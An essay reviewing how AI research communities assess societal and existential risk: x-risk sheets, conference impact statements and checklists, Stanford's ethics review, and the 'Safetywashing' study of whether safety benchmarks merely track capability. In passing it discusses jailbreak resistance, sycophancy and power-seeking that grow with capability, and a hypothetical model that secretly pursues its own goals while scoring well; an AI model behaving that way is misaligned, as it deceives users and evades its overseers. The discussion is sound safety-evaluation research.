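The argument about written claims is weaker. The critic could quote the sentence because Zou and colleagues had written it down, but complained that it was too general to be wrong. To refute the claim that forecasting could help political leaders, someone would have to show that it couldn't. A reader can check the explanation for box 7 against the paper's results but can't check the overview that way, and the overview contains the link to existential risk. Authors would be easier to challenge if they had to say how likely each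 step was, or why the same story would not work equally well for a paper on translation.

The colleague had no real answer to the complaint that people fill in such forms after deciding what to do. The hope was that reviewers and funders would examine the evidence for each answer and dispute the wrong ones. Their objections could affect which project gets funded next, but the research is already finished by the time a sheet appears in a paper's appendix.

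Others in the discussion disagreed about indirect effects, which the sheet lets authors count. A former policy trainee in the European Parliament had met many people in AI policy who justified their jobs by indirect benefits, such as building the field or gaining influence. The trainee had made the same mistake and wanted people to be very sceptical of work with unpromising direct effects. Someone replied that indirect effects are often very large, citing a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after founding a cryptocurrency exchange. This was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The indirect effect was large, but it would have been hard to estimate in July.

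### Prizes for explaining existential risk

Researchers soon had a financial reason to write about existential risk. The organisers of the Machine Learning Safety workshop, held on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed their relation to existential risk. To win a share of the second half, authors had to explain that relation adequately and engage with existing arguments about existential risks or about strategies for reducing them. The ML Safety Newsletter described the subject more broadly, as reducing "catastrophic or existential risks", so a paper about a disaster that humanity could recover from might also have qualified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, lists the workshop among its past projects.

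The requirement to engage with existing arguments improves on the sheet, where this is optional. But the criteria had nothing equivalent to the questions about capabilities, the part of the forecasting sheet that best withstood the critic's objections.

The prize also created the incentive the critic was worried about, since a team could add a few pages on existential risk to a finished paper for a chance at the money. But a routine answer is less likely to succeed in a prize competition than on a form, because judges have to compare the analyses and choose between them.

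Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported, in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, that one of the best-paper awards went to *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It uses penalties based on the program's impact to prevent side effects while still letting the program complete its task. That award was for the research itself. The winners of the money for risk analyses are harder to trace, and without their analyses it is difficult to tell what the judges considered adequate.

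### Later use of the sheet

There appears to be no count of the papers that include an x-risk sheet. Besides the five examples and the forecasting paper, one probable case is *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022), also presented at NeurIPS, whose authors include Mazeika and Hendrycks. The paper released datasets of more than 80,000 videos labelled with the emotions they induce, as a step towards recommendation systems that promote viewers' wellbeing, not just watch time. It has an appendix on how the work bears on risks from advanced AI, according to the seventh issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which does not call the appendix an x-risk sheet.

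Both papers date from 2022 and came from the sheet's authors and their collaborators. It is unclear whether any unconnected group has adopted the sheet, or whether anyone was still using it in 2025 or 2026. Two cases are too few to show that the practice stopped. There may well be other papers with sheets, since authors put them in appendices, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss them.

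CAIS has continued to offer prizes, including $250,000 for new benchmarks that assess and reduce risks from AI, through its SafeBench competition. SafeBench rewards the benchmarks themselves, so it is closer to the workshop's best-paper awards than to the workshop's prizes for explaining existential risk.

How widely the sheet is used matters for Hendrycks's original proposal. Readers could be suspicious of a safety paper without a sheet if nearly every other one had it. But if only a few authors include one, readers can't infer anything from a missing sheet, and anyone who would have trouble with the questions can leave it out.

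## Impact statements at machine-learning conferences

The critic who compared x-risk sheets to students' safety questionnaires was predicting what would happen if many researchers had to fill them in. NeurIPS had already tried something similar in 2020, when it required all authors to write about how their work might affect society. Several teams of researchers have since read those statements.

### The 2020 requirement

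Authors had to include a "broader impact" statement on the ethical aspects of their work and its positive and negative consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose papers were very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), the organisers wanted researchers to consider "nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

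It was unclear what would happen to an author who wrote a bad impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the NeurIPS FAQ page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. If reviewers raised ethical concerns about a paper and its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers saw only 13 papers. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) puts that year's submissions at more than 9,400, so about one in 700 reached the advisers. The organisers rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

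### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted anything over 60 words as an attempt, read the 361 shorter statements, and found 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. They counted 45 of the 74 ambiguous statements as opt-outs, so the share could reasonably have been anywhere from 7% to 11%. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers.

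The other 90% includes many thin statements, because a statement of 61 empty words counted as an attempt. The median length was 138 words and the mean was 169, or about seven sentences. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some team members contributed mainly to this analysis. The requirement therefore left room for serious work. But GPT-3 was a large advance in general capabilities, so a thorough statement does not show that a paper lowers the risk from advanced AI.

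Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much authors wrote about benefits and harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation", which appeared in only 37% of statements. They call the method a crude proxy. An author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the method would miss it, so the statements may favour benefits more than the counts indicate.

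Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements. One of the three researchers sorted passages into themes, all three met regularly to check the sorting, and they stopped when new statements added little. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). These percentages rest largely on one person's reading. Statements often presented efficiency as a benefit without explaining what society would gain from it. Some covered only benefits, and some denied outright that the work could do any harm, though Nanayakkara and colleagues don't say how many.

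The statements also varied widely in how specific they were. One team worked through the effects of its method on parole decisions, while others only named a field. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, if only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when effects might occur, and those usually only distinguished immediate effects from long-term ones. One paper on reinforcement learning listed benefits, then added that any such method might find military uses and that this one was "no exception". Readers learn nothing about the paper from that remark, because it is true of every paper in the field. The critic had a similar complaint about the forecasting paper's sheet.

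Existential risk barely features in these results. Nanayakkara and colleagues list no type of impact that concerns extinction or loss of control over AI. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "safety" 202 times, so at most 11% of the statements contained it, and some of those were probably about things like self-driving cars.

### From a statement to a checklist

Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, replaced the impact statement with a checklist. Authors had told the conference that they wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in discussing it. The chairs put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would notice the questions earlier. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward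 candour. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

These changes were reasonable, but they also made it easier to write nothing. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. To check the search, they read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found no discussion in any. The sample was small: if a tenth of those papers did contain a discussion, a dozen would still include none of them more than a quarter of the time. Even then, the total would be only about 40%, far below the 90% who had made some attempt the year before.

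Among authors who still discussed impacts, the median discussion in the main text was 113 words, slightly shorter than in 2020. Liu and colleagues coded 231 of these discussions and found that 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, while only five papers put one into practice. In 14%, malicious users were mentioned, often in terms suggesting that authors could do nothing about such users. Other authors left the problem to practitioners or future researchers, or argued that their whole subfield shared it.

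So the requirement mostly got people to write something, but not to write it well. Jessica Hullman, who worked on both studies with Nanayakkara, suggests in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that authors discuss impacts in their survey of related work and cite experts who have already studied them. This would draw on a skill that machine-learning researchers already have. A commenter replied that authors would hunt for any citation at the deadline and copy citations to the same few critical papers for years, which would be worse than harmless padding. As a proper test, the commenter proposed that a conference drop the requirement for a random half of papers and compare the effects of the two halves a year later. None of the studies of the NeurIPS statements had a comparison group like that, so they can describe what authors wrote but not whether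 writing it changed anything.

### The forms in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a", and the conference rejects any paper that lacks a checklist without reviewing it. According to the 2025 FAQ, NeurIPS does not require a separate section on broader impacts.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept the free-text version. For 2026, it allows unlimited space for an impact statement after the eight-page paper. It exempts position papers, whose authors should explain the impact of the view they argue for anyway. When ICML introduced the requirement, it offered a ready-made text for authors with little to add. Hullman quotes it: the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warned authors to think before using it, because the statement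 would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper. A standard sentence spares authors from inventing a connection, which was one of the critic's worries about x-risk sheets, but readers can't tell whether an author thought about the question and found nothing or pasted in the sentence without thinking.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover research on processing human language, use a checklist based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. ACL Rolling Review, which runs their shared review process, expects authors to fill it in and to discuss the work's limitations and any effects on society in the paper itself. Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have come with their completed checklists, so anyone can read the answers. ACL Rolling Review announced this policy in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

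Question A2 of the *Responsible NLP Checklist* is whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues ticked "yes" for their 2026 paper on finding inconsistencies in documents and wrote "Limitations section." Dejl, Barry and colleagues also ticked "yes" for a paper on measuring whether generated text leaves out important facts, and wrote "Ethical Considerations".

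It would be unfair to dismiss these answers as box-ticking. The authors were asked whether their paper includes a discussion, and they said where to find it. Neither paper is an obvious source of danger, so a short discussion might be enough. Lovering and colleagues also answered "no" to three questions where that answer was less flattering, including whether an ethics board had approved their data collection, and gave a reason or a pointer each time. Two checklists are also too few to show what is typical.

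However, the completed form doesn't show whether a section answers the question it is given for. Lovering and colleagues gave the same section for the questions about limitations and risks. A limitation is a flaw in the study, such as a small dataset, while a risk is a harm the study might cause in the world. One section could cover both, but the form gets the same tick whether it does or not, so someone would have to read the section to judge.

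### When a reader objects

In 2021, NeurIPS had ethics reviewers comment on papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Liu and colleagues analysed the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviewers engaged with the details of the papers. One pointed out that a method for identifying people from their decisions might interest marketers and the police, and another recommended dropping an experiment that predicted how attractive people are. Only 6% of the reviews recommended removing material, while two thirds recommended adding it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions every time. The public reviews probably cover the more cooperative cases, since the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. The conference also checked promised changes only when they were a condition of acceptance.

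Promises like these may not last. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied what authors do once a reviewer no longer has power over them. The study used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were unsuccessful. The researchers searched for later versions of the unsuccessful papers, checked the candidates by hand, and identified 446 resubmissions. They then compared the part of the research that the reviewer had objected to with the same part of each new version.

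In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153, they had changed mainly the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on harms. Only 76, or 17%, had changed the methods or procedures in question, such as by removing personal identifiers or adding a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

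The 17% is hard to interpret without knowing how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. Some of the flags may have been mistaken, since usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern. A researcher who abandoned a project because of a flag would not appear in the sample. The dropped concessions are more informative, because those authors had agreed to a change and then didn't make it. Nishi and colleagues interviewed only three of the 25 authors they invited, but one of them described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". That view would explain why authors treat an objection as an obstacle to publication instead of a reason to do different research.

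### Making grant money depend on review

Researchers have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments by the time they submit a paper to a conference. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, before researchers receive funding. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year, when they ran it for a Stanford institute that funds AI research.

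Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then give general principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them. The institute chooses on merit which proposals it wants to fund and passes them to a panel of academics from fields including anthropology, computer science and philosophy. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from outside it. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and decides which teams must respond. Those teams then revise their plans in discussion with the panel's chairs. The institute makes the final decision and releases no money until the process is over.

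The requirement to explain the design was a response to early statements, in which applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues began asking what the team would do about the risk, a question that is harder to answer with a general remark.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones (29%) had to respond to the panel, which eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. When the panel asked a large project on AI tutors how it would avoid replacing teachers, the team committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. The panel got a weaker commitment from a project on sensing stress at work, which employers or governments could use for surveillance. After a meeting and a second response, that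 team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in its papers, even though its funding depended on the review.

The leaders of 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their research. Interviews with 16 grantees suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change, and one of these was thinking of making privacy the main question of the research. Six expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect, and the last thought the review could have had one, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

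Four out of 16 is not obviously better than the 17% at ICLR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Stanford, because every paper in the ICLR sample had drawn an objection, whereas ten of the 15 projects in the interviews had passed without having to respond. But the Stanford figures were self-reported by researchers soon after they received a grant, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. There was also no comparison group.

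Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the ethics and society review again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to an interview in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grants were the first it reviewed.

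Stanford's process differs from a conference form in several ways at once, so these studies can't show which difference matters most. Timing probably matters a lot. The NeurIPS ethics reviewers were knowledgeable and gave detailed feedback, but they mostly asked for more text, which is about all that authors can easily change in a finished paper. The ICLR results suggest that consequences matter too, and that they must last. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that objections aren't lost when a paper is rejected. Expert readers and feedback seem to help mainly by finding what the authors missed, which a checklist with a "yes" box can't do.

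### How far this carries over to existential risk

In 2020, NeurIPS required all authors to write an impact statement, including those who proved theorems about optimisation and had no wish to discuss society. If only safety papers needed x-risk sheets, as Hendrycks's colleague preferred, their authors should have more to say, so the NeurIPS results may be too pessimistic about them. But the incentives also differ, because authors writing about possible harms are tempted to leave them out, while authors explaining how a paper reduces existential risk are tempted to exaggerate. The short, evasive statements of 2020 are evidence about omission but provide little evidence about exaggeration.

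Good readers are also easier to find for the harms that most impact statements cover. Researchers have measured bias in deployed systems many times, so a panellist can say what usually goes wrong and whether a proposed test would catch it. Nobody has that kind of experience with human extinction. When two of Stanford's evaluators independently sorted a sample of the statements and comments by type of risk, their kappa averaged 0.96, but they only had to agree on which risks people had mentioned. A judge of existential relevance has to decide whether a risk is serious or a remedy good enough, which is much harder.

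The Stanford case closest to a catastrophic risk involved an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic, which someone could use to design poisons. The researchers noticed this after reading the examples in the form, and offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel pressed them to do more. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The form prompted real deliberation, but this also depended on a clear threat model and on the researchers still being able to decide how to release the tool. A team that publishes a general method for making models reason better has much less control over what others do with it.

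When the Stanford process works, it makes a project less harmful, but it does not settle whether the project is worth doing. One medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This may not matter much for most grants, because the institute has already judged the project's merit. It matters more for a paper that improves both safety and capabilities.

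## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures more than capability

An author who fills in an x-risk sheet can simply argue that the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with a measurement. They checked whether more capable models also scored better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If they do, a company can raise its safety score just by training a larger model, then advertise that model as safer. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and Mazeika, his co-author on the x-risk sheet, helped write it up.

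### How the test works

The test needs a single number for each model's general capabilities. Ren and colleagues collected many models' scores on benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, answering medical exam questions and common sense. They standardised the scores to give every benchmark an average of 0 and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted total on which the models differ most. A benchmark gets a larger weight if its results agree closely with those of the others. Each model's weighted total is its capabilities score.

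The table shows the calculation for five invented models, with three invented capability benchmarks and two invented safety benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 10 | −2.04 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 30 | −1.24 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 | −0.38 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 50 | 1.61 | 55 | 75 |
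| E | 80 | 50 | 40 | 2.06 | 70 | 65 |

Model E scored 80 on knowledge. The average is 60 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so E's standardised score is (80 − 60) / 14.1 = 1.41. Its standardised scores for reasoning and maths are 1.41 and 0.71. The analysis gives the three benchmarks weights of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, so E's capabilities score is

0.62 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 1.41 + 0.54 × 0.71 = 2.06

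In this example, the capabilities score captures about 85% of the variation in the three sets of results.

The last step is to compare capability with safety. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. The truthfulness quiz puts the models in the same order as capability does, except that B and C are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Jailbreak resistance is how often a model withstands prompts designed to get round its safety training. Its squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is only 0.1. On these figures, a developer could expect a more capable model to do better on the quiz, but not to resist jailbreaks better.

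Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse on safety.

### Results for the models of 2024

The preprint covers 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 27 base models without that tuning. All were open models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The capabilities score came from 12 benchmarks and captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. For base models, it had a correlation of 0.965 with the computing power used in training. This correlation is good evidence that the score reflects something general, because computing power played no part in calculating it.

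For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low. The table gives their main results for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench: quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
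| | Chatbot Arena: users' votes between two anonymous models | 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI: behaving well in text-based games | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous: avoiding stereotypes when information is missing | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs: avoiding common American stereotypes | 0.29 |
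| | Discrim-Eval: equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY: questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 |
| Robustness | ANLI: questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
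| | AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Misuse | WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on one benchmark instead of with the capabilities score.

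Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The share depends on which benchmarks one includes and whether one counts subjects within a benchmark separately, such as the three in WMDP. The variation within areas is more informative. In machine ethics, more capable models were better at recognising what is right, which ETHICS tests, but were also more likely to flatter the user. If a company reported only the ETHICS score, it would be giving a measure close to general knowledge.

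Research on bias provides a real example of this. The BBQ benchmark includes questions whose answers are in the passage, intended as a contrast to its ambiguous questions. Scores on these easier questions had a 0.77 correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless used them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

The two calibration results differ because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. It is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what happened, which equals a calibration error plus a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is 90% sure of each answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a root-mean-square calibration error of zero. But if we score only whether the chosen answer was right, their Brier scores are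 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues recommend root-mean-square calibration error for comparing models because it leaves out the accuracy term.

Ren and colleagues also argue that intuition is a poor guide to these correlations. For most areas, the preprint includes Hendrycks's list of "dubious" arguments for and against working on the problem. On robustness, one argument is that a superintelligent system would obviously not fall for simple tricks, and another is that even intelligent creatures suffer from optical illusions. A researcher could not have predicted from either argument that ANLI and jailbreak benchmarks would correlate so differently with capability. But nobody asked researchers to predict the correlations beforehand, so the study did not measure how good their intuition is. Intuition was right about weapons knowledge, where Ren and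 colleagues skipped the list because they thought the negative correlation was obvious.

### The "bitter lesson" for safety research

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly designed clever methods for the computers they had, only to be overtaken by simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. Ren and colleagues apply this to safety, arguing that if a safety property improves as models get larger, developers will improve it anyway in pursuit of capability. Safety researchers should therefore concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's blog post about the paper, adds that there may be little computing power for safety research if AI begins to automate AI development, so researchers should not use it on goals that amount to making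 models more intelligent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already applied this argument about counterfactual impact to anomaly detection, and it is a good argument, though limited.

The preprint ends by recommending that people who create safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and try to design benchmarks where it is low. It also recommends that companies not claim to have improved safety unless the improvement is larger than their progress in capability would explain.

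Ren and colleagues say that safety methods should instead *raise* the correlation between capability and safety scores. If a new training technique makes larger models reliably harder to jailbreak, then further scaling will help with jailbreaks too, and researchers can move on to other problems. They cite training on human feedback as a partial success, crediting it with making larger models less toxic. So researchers should look for problems where the correlation is low and try to raise it. A high correlation may therefore be the result of successful safety research, but a judge can't tell whether it is from the number alone.

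### The preprint and the published version

The version published at NeurIPS differs from the preprint more than usual. In it, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models, 24 base models and 14 capability benchmarks, and the capabilities score captured 71% of the variance for one group of models and 72% for the other. GPQA, a safety benchmark in the preprint, became a capability benchmark. This is consistent with its high correlation with the capabilities score, but it also shows that someone has to decide which tests count as safety tests before calculating anything.

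The published version is also milder in tone. The preprint dismisses "alignment theory", meaning abstract arguments about what deep learning systems will do, as a counterproductive guide to research. The published version leaves this out and barely uses the word "safetywashing" outside the title. It describes a high correlation as good news if the benchmark measures something meaningful, and recommends that researchers keep measuring properties that improve with scale. The published text may be based on a draft older than the preprint, so the milder tone is not necessarily a retreat. A co-author commented on the blog post that an earlier draft had put more emphasis on different classes of model, as the published version does.

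Some results also changed sign between the preprint and the published version. The correlation for power-seeking in the MACHIAVELLI games is −0.46 in the preprint, meaning that more capable models sought more power, and 0.46 in the published version, meaning that they sought less. Because the sizes match, one version probably has the scale reversed, but there is no mention of the problem in either. For BBQ Ambiguous, the figure for chat models went from −0.37 to 0.29. This may be a copying error, because the preprint has exactly −37.3% for another bias benchmark too. According to the published appendix, Brier scores get slightly worse with capability, but in the preprint they improve almost in step with accuracy.

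These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, because the figures for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and WMDP are nearly the same in both versions. But power-seeking is the listed property most closely connected to existential risk, and a reader can't tell from the two versions whether it gets better or worse as models improve.

### From "correlated" to "not safety progress"

A reader of the blog post objected that more capable models are often newer, and that developers may have given newer models more safety training. Suppose the developer of E, one of the invented models, trains it against jailbreaks and its resistance rises from 65 to 90. The correlation then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the benchmark and every model's capabilities have not changed. Someone who saw only the new correlation might credit scale for an improvement that came from safety training.

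The base models provide a partial check because they have not had the tuning in which developers usually do most of their safety training. Among base models, the correlations in the preprint were still 0.70 for TruthfulQA, 0.70 for ETHICS, 0.75 for ANLI and 0.91 for QuALITY, so safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for those four. The objection is stronger for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. For a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, it was −0.20 among base models and 0.40 among chat models.

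One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. The author did not claim that the correlations would hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, and called them "a practical starting point" for finding out which problems will persist. The author also thought the method made most sense within one class of models, or even one family. This reply is fair, but it claims much less than the preprint's statement that alignment evaluations "largely measure" capability and computing power.

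The results for image classifiers show most clearly how the choice of models can change the answer. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues compared models with anywhere from little or no adversarial training to a great deal, and found a correlation of −0.42 between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. In the published version, they looked only at models trained against fairly strong attacks and found a strong positive correlation. Both results are probably right. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, so comparing models with different amounts of it produces a negative correlation. Among models with similar amounts, the better classifiers are both more accurate and more resistant to attack.

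The choice of capability benchmarks matters as well. In the published version, Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.37 with mathematics, which is clearly low by the preprint's standard, and 0.71 with knowledge, which is about as high as the typical capability benchmark. They also found that removing any one capability benchmark usually had little effect on the models' capabilities scores. But they didn't try removing models one at a time, which would have been a more useful check. Eight of the 26 chat models in the preprint are different sizes of Qwen1.5. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.7, and the tables of correlations don't include intervals.

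If conferences or funders started to require a low correlation, a benchmark's creators could exploit this freedom. The reader who raised the point about safety training also noted that they could lower the correlation by choosing models with particular safety training. They could also make the test noisier, since random scores don't correlate with anything.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the problem is under control, because Spearman's correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every invented model got half as many quiz answers right, E would score only 35, but the correlation would still be 0.9. Another reader suggested that the slope, which is how much the safety score rises for a given gain in capability, might be a better measure of whether a company could use a benchmark for safetywashing. An author replied that the team had not thought closely about this, and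 that a benchmark on which all models score about the same may be hard to exploit even if the correlation is high.

A property that improves with scale may still be inadequate when models first become dangerous. A safety team that achieved the improvement two years early could then prevent a disaster, so research on the problem would be worthwhile despite the correlation. Ren and colleagues accept part of this argument in the published version, noting that scaling will improve some properties without completely solving the problem, and that further safety work is then justified.

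I think the most serious difficulty is that benchmark scores can improve with scale while the underlying problem does not. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could score very well, and a more capable one would score even better. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous failures of alignment persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That is a reason to distrust the benchmarks, but not to stop working on alignment. In a footnote to the blog post, the team makes a similar concession and adds that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and the team thought the correlation for sycophancy might change in the same way. Anyone judging work on the models of 2026 should therefore recalculate the correlations instead of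 relying on those from 2024.

### When a benchmark passes the test

A low correlation is even weaker evidence, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have one. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The bias benchmarks in their study had low correlations, but they test stereotypes and unfair decisions, and connecting those to human extinction would take a long argument.

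WMDP consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe. Its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY's, but negatively, so the least capable models tend to look safest. Ren and colleagues consider it hard to misuse because a company can't improve its score by scaling up. It is still useful for testing a method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model, as long as researchers check that the model keeps its other knowledge.

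Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) tested only for known risks with predefined prompts, while two looked for dangers that nobody had anticipated. They did not repeat the correlation test, but their results suggest that a benchmark could pass it and still miss unanticipated dangers, which could well be the source of an existential catastrophe.

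They also found that 166 benchmarks relied on the share of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those justified the distinction on some principle. A model that insults people in 1% of tests and a model that explains how to make a pathogen in 1% of tests could therefore get the same score.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores for how often people make each kind of request. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Multiplying the share it answered by how common such requests are in real conversations gives about one answered self-harm request in every 90,000 queries of all kinds, and one answered request for sexual content in every 110. Their table has a lower figure for sexual content than the one their formula gives, which is used here. The adjustment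 makes sense for everyday harms. For catastrophic risk it could be misleading without a measure of severity, because requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably very rare and one useful answer could matter more than all the others.

### Judging a paper instead of a benchmark

In a review of its work in 2024, the Center for AI Safety presented the results as evidence about much existing "safety" work as well as benchmarks. The correlations alone don't support this broader claim, because they come from comparing different models, whereas many safety papers compare one model with itself before and after a change.

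Suppose a team trains a chat model to stop repeating misconceptions, and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points while its scores on capability benchmarks stay the same. The 0.81 correlation between TruthfulQA and capability across models is no reason to dismiss this result, because the gain didn't come from using a more capable model. Ren and colleagues accept the same point about the Brier score, which may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

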